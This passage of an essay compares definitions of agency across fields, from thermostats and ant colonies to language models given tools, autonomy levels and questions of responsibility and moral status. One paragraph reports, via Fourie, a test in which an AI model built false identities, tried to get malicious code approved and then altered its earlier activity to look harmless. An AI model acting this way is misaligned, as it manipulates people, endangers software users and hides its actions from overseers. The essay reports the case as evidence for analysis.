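The self-correcting thermostat, which reverses its commands if they make the room colder, shows what each definition leaves out. Someone using the intentional stance would treat it like an ordinary thermostat until the heater changed. Kenton and colleagues would distinguish the two from the start. Barandiaran and colleagues would group them together because the householder still sets the dial. These differences bear on separate predictions about whether a device will respond to a cold room, whether it will cope with a reversed heater, and whether it will do anything to keep itself going.

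The bacterium makes it difficult to treat these as three degrees of a single property, as a monist might, with the thermostat near the bottom and living things near the top. The bacterium is Barandiaran and colleagues' model case of an agent. But if its response to food is as fixed as a thermostat's, it would keep swimming toward the same chemical after an experimenter had made the chemical poisonous. On its own, it would then fail Kenton and colleagues' test, and it would pass only together with the evolutionary process that produced it. The self-correcting thermostat passes that test but doesn't meet Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. Neither system is simply more of an agent than the other, so a single scale would have to leave out one of the two differences.

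In the table, the verdicts on the broken thermostat, and all those under Barandiaran and colleagues, are inferences from the definitions.

| Definition | Working thermostat | Broken thermostat, always "20°" | Rock | Purpose it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Not an agent, because its norm comes from the householder | Not an agent | Not an agent | Explaining and building the simplest systems that act on their own behalf |
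| Dennett's intentional stance | Just about an agent | Not an agent, because "it sends out 20°" predicts everything | Not an agent, because physics predicts it better | Quick prediction by an observer with limited knowledge |
| Orseau and colleagues | Undecided, so the observer's initial belief largely settles it | A device, unless "send out 20°" is an admissible goal | A device when it falls, though one that happens to block a pipe may pass for an agent | Judging a system from a record of its behavior |
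| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with its designers | Not an agent, even with its designers, if it broke by accident | Not an agent | Finding out what a system is trying to influence, for safety analysis |

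## The ant colony: whether one theory of agency can serve every science

People who hesitate to call a thermostat an agent are often more willing to see purpose in an ant colony, but they then have to say whether the agent is the ant or the colony. Thousands of harvester ants leave a nest to forage, each following a few simple rules. An ant follows trails of pheromone, a chemical signal, adds to the trail when it is carrying food, and walks around obstacles. No ant directs the others, yet if somebody moves the food, the workers shift to the new site, and if somebody blocks a path, they find another.

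*A Phylogeny of Agents*, a 2025 post from the research group Equilibria Network, uses the colony to ask why scientists in different fields mean different things by "agent". It suggests that an economist would describe the colony as a market, a biologist as a superorganism (a colony that functions as a single organism), and a cognitive scientist as an information-processing system. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, compares more fields, including control theory and evolutionary biology, and uses slime mold and bacteria as examples.

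### Five models of the same ants

The table applies these five approaches to the colony. Some entries are inferences, because the post does not state every goal and prediction, and it uses other organisms as its examples for the control theorist and evolutionary biologist.

| Scientist | What counts as the agent | Its goal | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | Each ant | The best return on its foraging | Workers leave weak trails for strong ones, so labor moves to the richest food |
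| Biologist | The colony, with ants as its cells | Survival and reproduction | After a loss or a threat, workers change tasks and the colony recovers its balance |
| Cognitive scientist | The colony, as an information processor | A good choice between food sources despite uncertainty | The choice depends on the information stored in the trails |
| Control theorist | Any feedback loop, in an ant or in the colony | Keeping some quantity, such as the food store, near a set level | Foraging increases when the store runs low and slackens when it is full |
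| Evolutionary biologist | Whatever natural selection acts on, here the colony | Fitness | A foraging rule spreads over generations if colonies that follow it leave more offspring colonies |

These models mostly predict different things, so they could all be right. Evolutionary biologists, for example, use the replicator equation, which Hallgren applies to bacteria:

- dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is the share of the population that follows rule i, f_i is the fitness of its followers, and f̄ is the average fitness. Suppose that 20 percent of colonies keep their foragers at home on dry days and have a fitness of 1.5, while the rest have a fitness of 1. The average is 1.1, so the cautious colonies' share grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 per unit of time. No ant or colony has to foresee the benefit. The equation doesn't predict where the foragers will be in an hour, which is what the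 economist wants to know.

Control theorists work on the shorter timescale. Slime mold is a single-celled organism that spreads through a maze as a network of tubes, withdraws from unsuccessful branches, and settles on the shortest route between sources of food. Hallgren gives this model of it:

- dρ_i/dt = α(ρ*_i − ρ_i) + β Σ_j (ρ_j − ρ_i)

The density of tube segment i is ρ_i, its set level is ρ*_i, and the sum runs over the neighboring segments j. The constants α and β determine how strongly a segment's density moves toward its own set level and toward its neighbors' densities. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, a segment with density 6, set level 10, and two neighbors with densities 8 and 5 gains density at a rate of 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 2.1. This is close to a thermostat's rule, with neighbors added. If the set levels are fixed, the equation gives a busy tube no way to grow at the expense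 of an idle one, so it can't explain on its own why slime mold abandons dead ends.

Some apparent disagreements between fields come from vocabulary. The control theorist's model has no memory beyond the present state of the system, while the cognitive scientist finds a memory in the colony's trails. But if the system includes the ground between the nest and the food, the strength of a trail is part of its present state. Once they agree on that boundary, both should predict that fewer ants will visit a site after rain washes away its trail.

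Other disagreements are real. According to Hallgren, a cognitive scientist would deny that slime mold is an agent because it has no memory and no representation of a goal, and would predict that it only reacts and learns nothing from one maze to the next. A developmental biologist would call it goal-directed and expect it to meet new challenges in ways that go beyond simple feedback. Hallgren reports that different predictions hold in different contexts, but describes no experiment that tests these two predictions against each other. Oddly, the cognitive scientist in the post finds a mind-like system in an ant colony, while the one in the paper finds none in slime mold, so opinions may vary as much within a field as between fields.

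One reader of *A Phylogeny of Agents* objected that the economist's "price signals" are not really there, because no ant pays anything. The reader compared them to the shifting clusters people see in a regular grid of dots, although the dots never change. The author replied that seeing clusters doesn't help anyone predict anything about the dots, whereas economists can use their mathematics to predict how decentralized systems coordinate. That is a good reply if the predictions hold up, but the post cites no studies of ants. The trail also only partly resembles a market. A strong trail attracts labor, as a high price does, but ants have no budgets and keep no profits, so an economist who expected them to hold out for better terms would presumably be wrong.

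### Why fields might need different concepts

*A Phylogeny of Agents* starts from Dennett's intentional stance and from the argument of Abel and colleagues that agency depends on a reference frame. If calling something an agent is a way of predicting it, then fields that predict different things should have developed different concepts of agency, much as Darwin's finches evolved different beaks for different foods. The post proposes tracing how each concept arose. Concepts with a common ancestor might be safe to combine, while those from distant branches might conflict when researchers apply them to the same system.

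The taxonomy contains a good example of such ancestry. Behavioral economists and evolutionary biologists both use game theory, which classically assumed fully rational players. Behavioral economists kept the reasoning but limited it. In their "level-k" models, a level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player picks the best response to level-0 players, and so on, and most people in experiments seem to stop at level 1 or 2. Evolutionary biologists replaced the reasoning with natural selection. But the example also counts against the proposal, because the two models share an ancestor and still make incompatible assumptions about whether the players think. The history of two models is at best a hint about where to look, and one has to compare their assumptions to know whether they can be combined.

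The post's practical example is a company run entirely by AI systems. An economist might find that it obeys the law, responds to prices and makes money for its shareholders. A decision theorist might find that it pursues exactly the objective its designers set. A researcher in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together, might find that it is driving a harmful race between firms. A biologist might find it efficient but fragile, like a field planted with a single variety of crop. The post concludes that the firm can be both aligned and misaligned, depending on the kind of agency one ascribes to it. But the four experts could be describing one agent, because they tested it against different things (the law, its own objective, the interests of others and the risk of a shock), and a firm can pass some of these tests and fail others. The example is a good reason to consult more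 than one field before trusting such a company, but a weak reason to think it is several agents.

Hallgren also compared six fields feature by feature, marking whether each feature was "necessary" or "sufficient" for the field's predictions. Hallgren often uses "sufficient" to mean that a simple version of the feature is enough, which differs from its meaning in logic. Only goal-directedness and limits on computation were marked necessary in all six fields. Memory was necessary in four, while a minimal version sufficed for control theory and evolutionary biology. Theory of mind, the ability to model what others think, was necessary only in cognitive science. The group based an early version of the comparison on 10 to 15 papers per field and was unsure of its validity.

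One critic of the project pointed out that a tick in a table can hide the fact that different sciences mean different things by the same word. "Memory" in control theory is a state of the system, in biology it may be the genome, and in cognitive science it divides into several kinds. A monist might take goal-directedness as the common core of agency, but "goal" seems to have the same problem. A control theorist means a set level with which the system compares its present condition. An evolutionary biologist means fitness, which an ant never has to compare with anything.

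The same word can spread between fields without referring to the same phenomenon. Another critic observed that people say "evolution" when they mean development or just change, because they like terms that sound deep. This critic did not think that most uses of "agency" had spread in this way, and suggested that it might be a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for something that several communities interpret differently but that has enough fixed content to let them work together. That seems right for the ants, since an economist and a biologist can plan a foraging experiment without agreeing on who the agent is. It leaves open the same critic's question of why the word helps us predict ants and people but not rocks.

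### The standard model of an agent

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, would like to answer that question. *Agent foundations* describes their subject as a real-world phenomenon that does not depend on what an agent is made of, so that they can study it almost entirely with mathematics. Much of this work starts from expected-utility maximization. An expected-utility maximizer assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and estimates how probable each outcome is after each available action. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

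Arbital's *Standard agent properties* explains that utilities have to be quantities, because a ranking cannot be combined with probabilities. Suppose a colony ranks a rich patch of seeds above a poor one, and a poor one above nothing. The ranking alone does not settle whether its foragers should visit a poor patch that is certainly there or a site with a 50 percent chance of a rich patch and otherwise nothing. If the utilities are 10, 4 and 0, the gamble is better because its expected utility is 5, but if the poor patch is worth 6, the foragers should choose it instead.

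Some researchers also describe what an agent should have inside it. *Agent*, which sets out one group's model, lists a boundary, input and output channels, a model of the world, a representation of values, and a mechanism that uses the world model and the values to choose actions. The group considers all of these essential to "the unified phenomenon of agents". A colony has a rough boundary, and its trails might count as a crude model of where the food is. It is much harder to find anything in the colony that represents its values or any place where it compares possible plans.

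In 2019, Scott Garrabrant, an agent-foundations researcher, asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture, a question listed on LessWrong's *Agency* page. If it doesn't, a system could steer toward food as reliably as a planner without containing any of the planner's parts. Researchers who want to count the ant colony as an agent would then have to define agents by their behavior, and could infer little about their internal structure.

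### Is agency like personal identity?

One critic argues that agency is not a natural kind and compares it to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit thought that being the same person as a certain child consists only in having certain physical and psychological connections to that child. "Same person" summarizes those connections, which works well in ordinary life but can fail in strange cases. If surgeons put half of your brain into each of two bodies, and both survivors remembered your life, we could know everything about them and still be unable to say which one was you. On the critic's view, "agent" likewise summarizes facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. The summary works when people deal with each other but may mislead us about other systems, including AI.

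This critic worries most about the habit of treating the expected-utility maximizer as the ideal that all real agents approach. People often defend this ideal with the money pump argument. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange, and will end up with the original item and less money. But this shows only that preferences should not be circular, not that an agent must be able to compare every pair of options.

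The critic borrows an example from Parfit, in which someone would rather be a good writer than a bad one, and a good lawyer than a bad one, but has no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer. This person could switch from good writer to good lawyer, and then to slightly worse writer, without ever making a trade they objected to. They can avoid being exploited in this way by refusing to give up what they have for anything that is not definitely better. Defenders of the ideal can reply that a person who follows this rule is still maximizing something. The critic answers that this is true but nearly trivial, because almost any behavior maximizes something, whereas the ideal requires one numerical scale for all outcomes.

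This is a good argument against assuming that every capable agent must have a utility function, but other researchers doubted that it showed much about agency. One objected that the critic was discussing rationality rather than agency, since several accounts of agency do not mention expected utility. The critic partly agreed, but thought that people in AI safety often assume, without saying so, that agents will try to become rational. If so, one could reject that mistaken assumption and still believe that agents form a natural kind.

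The same researcher asked what "natural kind" meant here. On a view associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, a category is a natural kind if it is useful in our best science. By that standard, agency is probably as natural as many other concepts in biology. The critic's standard was stricter. It required either a clear boundary or a clear property that things have to some degree, but the critic admitted that "natural kind" might not meet it either. The critic's list of useful constructs includes money, weeds and temperature. If temperature is a construct, then constructs can have very exact theories, so calling agency a construct should not discourage anyone looking for a theory of it.

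Another reader suggested that agency might be fairly natural because natural selection tends to produce it in organisms that can sense, move and handle things, and training by reward tends to produce it in software. A monist needs this kind of answer, because it names a process. But it explains why there are many agents without showing that they work alike. The same reader thought that a utility function describing an organism's behavior would be about as complicated as its genome, and would not even be consistent in edge cases.

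The remaining, practical reply was that even if agency is only a lens, people want AI systems that achieve goals, and companies will make a great deal of money from systems that can run a business or trade stocks. Safety researchers therefore have to worry about goal-directed systems whatever they think of the concept. The critic accepted that the lens helps people imagine how things could go wrong, and recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. Describing uranium this way does not change it, but describing AI as a relentless pursuer of goals might change AI systems, because such descriptions can enter their training data. That is a reason to be careful about what one writes, but not a reason to think that the dangerous systems will not be built.

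### Physics or biology?

People in agent foundations often say that "we are confused about agency". *Deconfusion* calls the field "pre-paradigmatic" and says that researchers have strong intuitions about which formal objects they should be able to define but have not yet defined them. LessWrong's *Embedded Agency* points out that the standard theory puts the agent outside the world it reasons about, whereas real agents are part of that world and made of the same atoms. In *Selection Theorems*, johnswentworth doubts that utility functions are quite the right way to represent goals and notes that theorists attach utilities to different things, such as the outcomes of bets, states of the world or whole sequences of states.

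*We are confused about agency* argues, with about 65 percent confidence, that its title is wrong. It argues that statisticians, economists, game theorists and computer scientists already know a lot about agency and share powerful tools such as probability theory. The post compares agency to life. Living things evolve by natural selection, mostly store genetic information in DNA, and obey the laws of thermodynamics, but they work by a huge variety of mechanisms. Agency may be similar, with common problems, some common solutions and hard limits on what any agent can do.

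The author accepts that expected-utility maximization works well for ideal agents, but does not expect an elegant theory of bounded agents. Bounded agents have limited time, memory and computing power, so they cannot calculate every expected utility and need shortcuts. The shortcuts that work for foraging ants may be useless to a chess player. Different models might then suit different aspects of agency, with no single theory underlying them.

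One reply was that expected-utility theory has anomalies, and that anomalies usually mean a better theory can be found. Physicists before Einstein could also have said that their equations for space and time predicted accurately and that they should concentrate on practical problems. The author answered that replacing one elegant theory with another, as Einstein did, is unusual outside physics, and that nobody has shown why agency should be like physics in this respect.

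Another reader argued that if b measures how much computation an agent can do, a general theory of bounded agents should become the theory of unbounded agents as b goes to infinity, just as newer physical theories often reproduce older ones where the older ones apply. The author replied that a clean theory would have to meet this condition, but that the condition does not prove such a theory exists. That is correct, but the author's own expectation rests largely on intuitions from computer science, so both sides are mostly guessing about what future research will find.

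The comparison with life can also support the case for a single theory. As one participant observed, a biologist before Darwin could have pointed to Linnaeus's classification of species and concluded that the field was in good order. But biology still lacked the principle that explained much of that classification. Similarly, a table of the features that six sciences require of agents may be a useful guide to those sciences while giving little evidence about whether anyone will find a common explanation for the features.

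### What would settle the dispute

A theory that unified the field should yield the control theorist's equation, the economist's limited reasoners and the expected-utility maximizer as special cases, and show how to translate claims from one model into another. It should also correctly predict at least one thing about ants that none of the separate models predicted. A positive answer to Garrabrant's question would also help. Suppose someone proved that any system able to reach its goals through a wide enough range of disturbances must contain something like a model of the world, and experimenters then found that altering the corresponding part of a colony redirected its foraging as the proof implied. It would then be hard to maintain that agency is only a convenient summary.

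The opposite result would support the pluralists. Suppose an ant colony, a slime mold and a piece of software coped equally well with moved food and blocked paths, but their inner workings had nothing important in common and they failed in unrelated ways under new conditions. Knowing that all three were agents would then help us predict only what we had already observed. If this happened with many systems, it would be strong evidence that the separate models were not fragments of one theory. The failure to find such a theory so far is much weaker evidence, since people searched for a long time before Darwin found a unifying theory in biology.

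Some participants would be content with less than either result. In the discussion of *We are confused about agency*, one described agents as an "empirical cluster" of things that learn and plan to steer toward narrow targets, and preferred studying the properties of particular systems to deciding borderline cases. When asked to classify a list of examples, this participant counted an ant swarm and Amazon as agents, hesitated over the thermostat, and excluded natural selection. Someone with this view can still hope for a unified theory, but doesn't need it to draw a sharp line between agents and everything else. The theory of evolution, for example, explains both oaks and bacteria, even though biologists still disagree about where one species ends and another begins.

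## A language model with and without tools: which parts of agency matter for which question

The same language model can answer one question and stop, or spend all night searching the web, running code and writing files. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text, are the same in both cases. The difference is the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Many people would call the model a tool in the first case and an agent in the second. If they are right, some of what they mean by agency depends on software outside the model.

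*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the United States economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In the simplest arrangement, the model writes a few paragraphs and does nothing more until the user types again. If the answer recommends a dataset, the user has to download and analyze it.

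The next setup adds a harness with a web browser and a program for running code. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop continues until the report is finished, but the harness waits for the user's approval before consequential steps, such as logging in to a database. In the final setup, the user removes the approval requirement and goes to bed. The harness saves notes so that the model can continue a task too long for its working memory, and the user can read a log in the morning.

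In all three arrangements, the model only turns text into more text. "Delete the old files" is advice in a chat window, but if a harness passes the same words to a computer as a command, the files are deleted.

A yes-or-no definition of agency helps little here, and Longin (2020) explains why in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. A narrow definition, which requires an agent's own beliefs and desires to cause its actions, excluded every AI system that Longin considered. A broad one, which requires only that an agent interact with its environment in pursuit of a goal, included them all. Longin placed Barandiaran and his co-authors' three conditions in the broad group because every AI system has a programmed goal. But Fourie (2026) notes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that Barandiaran and Almendros later applied the same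 conditions to language models and concluded that the models are not agents. They presumably disagree with Longin about whether a goal programmed by someone else can be a system's own norm. Either reading of the conditions would probably classify all three arrangements the same way.

### Five dimensions and three profiles

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung gives each system a profile on five dimensions, the most basic of which is goal-directedness. At the minimal level, a system seeks out certain states in many situations and tries to restore them after a disturbance. Dung adopts Dennett's criterion of usefulness here, by which a chess program has goals but a pocket calculator doesn't, because the calculator doesn't keep seeking any state. At the higher level, a system represents how valuable different outcomes are and how its actions affect them, and uses both to choose. A system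 that acts from habit has only learned that an action tends to bring good results in a certain situation.

For Dung, one part of autonomy is acting without being prompted, as animals do and chatbots do not. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in, and can acquire goals they did not give it, much as a cat acquires new goals during its life. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. A system has none if it only informs a person who then acts, a little if it acts under a person's supervision, and a lot if it succeeds in the physical world without assistance or monitoring.

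Planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time, and systems that make longer plans score higher. Even a minimal planner must have learned to value some things as means to others. The remaining dimension is acting for reasons, which Dung calls intentionality. A system qualifies if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Dung leaves open whether a system could qualify in some easier way. Dung defines all five dimensions without mentioning consciousness.

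In Dung's account, a system that isn't even minimally goal-directed scores zero on every dimension of agency. Dung therefore doesn't count a robot that moves at random as an agent, even though it might start itself and knock things over. The other four dimensions are conceptually independent, so a system can score high on one and low on the rest.

Dung judges that language models without additions lack autonomy and efficacy. Most of the other entries in this table are inferences from the definitions.

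| Dimension | Answers one question | Acts with approval | Works unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal (Dung suggests the goal of predicting text accurately) | Minimal but easier to see, since it tries another source when a link is dead | The same, through more obstacles |
| Autonomy | None, because it waits for a prompt | Very little, because it keeps stopping for approval | Minimal at most, because it needs one prompt to begin but then keeps going |
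| Efficacy | None, because a person has to act on the text | Low, because a person supervises | Higher, but limited to what it can reach from a computer |
| Planning | It can write a plan but not carry it out | It carries out plans that a person can interrupt | It carries out the longest plans, if its notes preserve them |
| Acting for reasons | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The harness affects the model's efficacy most. It has the least effect on how the model chooses, since a model that acts from habit will still do so when it has a browser. Its effect on whether the model acts for reasons is harder to judge, because a loop lets the model reread and correct its earlier reasoning, which may or may not amount to reflection.

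Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a similar profile in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which describes systems by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They stress that a system's profile can change. Adding memory lets a system carry out longer sequences of actions, and adding tools can sharply raise its efficacy. A profile therefore has to name the harness as well as the model, or it will soon be out of date.

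### Who supplies the goal, and who supplies the plan

To see where each ability comes from, which a profile doesn't show, it helps to divide an agent into four parts: goals, awareness of the situation, the capacity to plan and the capacity to carry out plans. In a person, these may be too closely connected to separate. In other cases, different people or systems supply the parts, and scaffolding such as a meeting, a form or a piece of software passes information between them.

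People already divide these parts of agency among themselves. Someone who hires a coach sets the goal, knows their own life and does the acting, and gets only a plan from the coach. A patient who has tests and then follows a prescribed treatment at home relies on the doctor both for the plan and for awareness of the situation. An employee who builds a website to a client's brief can solve problems along the way without knowing why the client wanted the site. The executor of a will supplies everything except the goal, which came from someone who can no longer be consulted.

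When the model answers one question, it is in the coach's position, and has all four parts of agency only in combination with the user. When it uses tools with a user's approval, it is more like the employee, and when it runs overnight, it is close to the executor. The user supplies the goal in all three cases, but supplies fewer of the other parts each time.

A system can therefore plan well without wanting anything. A locksmith can work out how a burglar would enter a house without wanting to rob it. Likewise, an AI system might plan for any goal a user describes and have no goal of its own. This may be hard to achieve in a very capable planner, because the training that makes it capable could also give it goals that distort its plans. Developers could also insert such a goal deliberately. People have a similar worry that commissions distort the advice financial advisers give.

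The division still doesn't always settle what counts as part of an agent. If the overnight system has a budget and hires a freelancer to check its figures, the freelancer is a means of carrying out the system's plan but also a person with their own goals and plans. Whether to count the two as one agent depends on the question, as it does with the thermostat and its designers.

### Autonomy as the user's role

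Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a system is meant to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels of autonomy by varying only the user's role and keeping the model, tools and computer the same.

| Level | User's role | How the research request proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work. The system suggests search terms, summarizes reports and completes code |
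| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a plan that the user can edit. The user can take over the system's tasks at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The system leads, and asks for advice about the plan and sources. The user can comment or pause it but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The system asks for help only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The system does everything. The user can read a log or switch it off |

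The arrangement with approvals is at level 4, and the overnight one is at level 5. The single answer is closest to level 1, since the user directs the work and calls on the model when needed.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention, in a broad sense, and carry it out. A program that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency. It would have more agency and less autonomy if it had many tools but kept consulting its user. Dung uses "autonomy" differently. The calculator program is highly autonomous for Feng and colleagues because nobody supervises it, but it doesn't reach Dung's higher level because it learns nothing and acquires no goals.

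This way of grading is useful because it shows that a more capable model need not have less supervision. A developer can require a system to get approval even if it could finish the job alone. But the test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels doesn't fit this idea very well, because it seems to measure how much help a system needs, which is partly a matter of capability, and not how much its design allows. A tester first runs the system without help. If it fails to reach a set score, the tester adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. The level depends on the least involvement the system needed to succeed. A poor system that its developer built to run unsupervised would therefore get a low level, because it would need a lot of help.

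### The same behavior from different causes

Nothing so far separates two systems that behave alike for different reasons. For example, two travel assistants might have the same tools, work unattended, and buy the cheapest train ticket for every journey. Both have the line "buy the cheapest ticket" in their prompts. The prompted assistant is a general-purpose model that buys the cheapest ticket because of that line. The trained assistant would do so without it, because its developers rewarded it for saving money until it bought cheap tickets whatever the prompt contained.

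A traveler who is late for a funeral changes the instruction to "buy the fastest ticket". The prompted assistant buys a seat on the express. The trained assistant buys the cheapest ticket again, and the traveler misses the funeral.

The causal objection to a single concept of agency is that it groups these two assistants together. People call both of them agents because of what they do, but the same behavior can have different causes, and the two assistants will behave differently once somebody changes one of those causes. Knowing that a system is an agent therefore doesn't tell us how to redirect it. Someone who had only used prompted assistants would expect a new prompt to be enough, and would discover the mistake only when they needed to redirect the system.

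More detailed descriptions can also miss the difference. The assistants could have the same scores on Dung's dimensions, and both are at Feng and colleagues' level 5. Saying that their goals come from outside doesn't distinguish them either, since the traveler gave the prompted assistant its goal and the developers gave the trained assistant its goal. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that operators set most of the goals of current AI systems. According to Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre made a similar point at a May 2026 symposium and took externally assigned goals to be a major difference between AI agents and agents in the philosophical sense. The division into four parts distinguishes the two assistants better because anyone who uses it has to say where the goal is.

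To tell the prompted assistant from the trained one, an observer has to change the prompt. If each assistant buys the cheapest ticket 95 percent of the time when the prompt asks for it, a record of a thousand bookings under that prompt is equally likely to have come from either, and an observer who was undecided at the start will still be undecided at the end. Suppose the new prompt asks for the fastest ticket, on journeys where the cheapest train isn't the fastest, and the prompted assistant buys that ticket with probability 0.95 and the trained assistant with probability 0.05. One fast ticket then favors the prompted assistant by 19 to 1, so the undecided observer should now be 95 percent confident that it made the booking. If the bookings are independent, a second fast ticket raises the odds to 361 to 1 and the confidence to about 99.7 percent.

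A cheap ticket after the change is less conclusive, because the assistant might have misunderstood the instruction or lacked a timetable, or the harness might have failed to pass on the new prompt. One can check the log and ask the assistant which train is fastest. If it names the express and then buys a ticket for the slow train, it didn't do so out of ignorance. One can also delete the line altogether, which would leave the prompted assistant with no reason to prefer cheap tickets, while the trained assistant would go on buying them. The developers can also consult training records and copies of the model from before it was trained on fares. Dung adds that researchers can examine a system's algorithm and track its internal representations.

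Even if the behavior comes from training, the assistant may be calculating how to save money, or it may have a habit of using a website that used to be cheap. Psychologists distinguish the two in animals by outcome devaluation. They train an animal to press a lever for food, make the food unattractive, and see whether the animal keeps pressing. They deliver no food during this test, so the animal can't learn from the new outcome. We could test the assistant similarly by telling it that its usual website has doubled its prices. It should switch at once if it compares outcomes, but if it acts from habit, it will probably keep using the site until bad results or new training change the habit.

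Goals given in a prompt also depend on training, which taught the assistant to follow prompts, so one could say that following prompts is itself a trained goal. A system can also get some goals from the prompt and others from training. For example, it can let the user choose between speed and price but refuse to pay with a stolen card, whatever the prompt contains. We therefore have to identify the source of each goal separately.

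A language model can pursue goals that its prompt doesn't state. Fourie describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute about a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created false identities and tried to get one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which a system adopts because they help it reach its assigned goal. A different assignment might well have removed the reason for the false identities, but nobody could have predicted them from the prompt alone.

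The causal objection is a good reason to record the source of a system's goals, but a weaker reason to stop calling both assistants agents. The label still supports some predictions, such as that both assistants will probably try another booking site if one is down. But a traveler can't use the label to decide whether to rewrite the prompt or call the developers.

### Four questions about the same system

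Chai and Railton argue that the label "agent" has some value for predicting behavior. They list seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, assigning expected values to actions, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this more or less independently. They call these a "functional kind" because together they enable a system to pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. A sponge larva that swims toward a place to settle has some of them, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner that starts when dust builds up. A grain of sand in a current has none, even if it follows the same path as the larva, so we should expect only the larva to find a way around an obstacle.

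That prediction covers how a system will proceed, but not what it is trying to achieve. To determine that, one needs to know where its goal came from. Whether the system can learn also matters. If its weights stay fixed while the overnight system works, it can keep what it discovers only in its notes. If those notes are deleted, it may repeat a mistake the next day that it had already corrected.

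Oversight depends mostly on what a system can do before anybody can stop it. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) cites the ability to take several consequential actions quickly, before a person notices, as a mark of autonomy. For oversight, a system's efficacy and the user's role matter a great deal, while whether the system acts for reasons hardly matters. If a program deletes a company's customer database, the company needs better safeguards whether or not the program had a reason for deleting it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that generality affects which kinds of rules are needed, since a system that works in many domains can carry risks from one to another.

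Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which a system may operate, for a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool would require a renewed certificate, which seems right given how much a harness can change what a model can do. But if an approver tires of interruptions and approves everything, the system is at level 5 in practice, whatever level its certificate states. A low level also doesn't guarantee safety. Dung points out that a system without autonomy or efficacy could still do great harm by deceiving the people who act on its answers.

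Responsibility depends much less on a system's abilities. Fourie classifies agency by its nature (moral or legal), its mode (individual or collective) and its bearer (human or non-human), which gives eight combinations.

| Bearer and mode | Moral agency | Legal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human | Conventional, as with an adult who acts on moral reasons | Conventional, as with an adult who signs a contract |
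| Collective of humans | Contested, as when people blame a nation for an atrocity | Contested, as in claims for reparations |
| Non-human collective | Contested, as with a corporation's moral obligations | Conventional, as with a corporation that signs a contract |
| Non-human individual | Controversial, as with an AI system as a moral agent | Controversial, as with an animal or an AI system |

The corporation shows why moral agency is worth separating from legal agency. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name without anyone first proving that it has a mind. A court can order it to pay damages even though philosophers still disagree about whether it is a moral agent. Peter French argued that a corporation's organization chart and decision-making rules combine the acts of many people into a decision of the corporation itself. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions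 always originate in the members, and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as if" sense.

Fourie suggests that the law might one day recognize an AI system as an individual legal agent, particularly if nobody can adequately attribute its behavior to a human decision. Its developers, owners and deployers would still be responsible too. But recognition alone wouldn't compensate a victim, because an AI system, unlike most corporations, would have no assets to pay damages unless the law required somebody to provide them.

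For now, deciding who is responsible means tracing who did what. If the prompted assistant bought a slow ticket because the traveler had asked for the cheapest, the traveler has little to complain about. If the trained assistant ignored a request for the fastest, the complaint should go to its developers, or to a company that deployed it knowing of the fault. The two bookings could be identical, so the assistants' behavior alone wouldn't determine who is responsible.

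A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The dominant view, according to Dung, is that this depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. On that view, none of the five dimensions of agency determines whether a system has moral status. Some philosophers think that a form of agency could be enough without consciousness, and Dung's account helps to specify which form. Minimal goal-directedness would be necessary, since a system that seeks and avoids nothing has no interests based on agency. It wouldn't be sufficient, because those interests might not matter to the system. Long-term planning would add interests in the future, which may be part of what makes death bad. Reflecting on its interests and deciding to endorse them might be what makes a system's interests count morally.

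Efficacy, in Dung's sense, seems irrelevant to moral status. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has very little efficacy and matters just as much as anyone else. Taking away a model's browser is therefore a sensible way to limit what it can do, but it does little to settle whether anyone owes the model consideration.

At the symposium that Facal describes, the philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed three forms of agency with different moral implications. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behavior and adaptation, intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to assess and revise them. Sebo linked the last two more closely to moral status and responsibility, and thought it was better to discuss these capacities than to debate whether AI systems are "really" agents. He also warned against holding AI to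 stricter standards than humans, whose biology and upbringing shape their goals too. If he is right, the fact that a system's goals came from outside it doesn't by itself show that the system lacks moral status.

### When somebody has to decide

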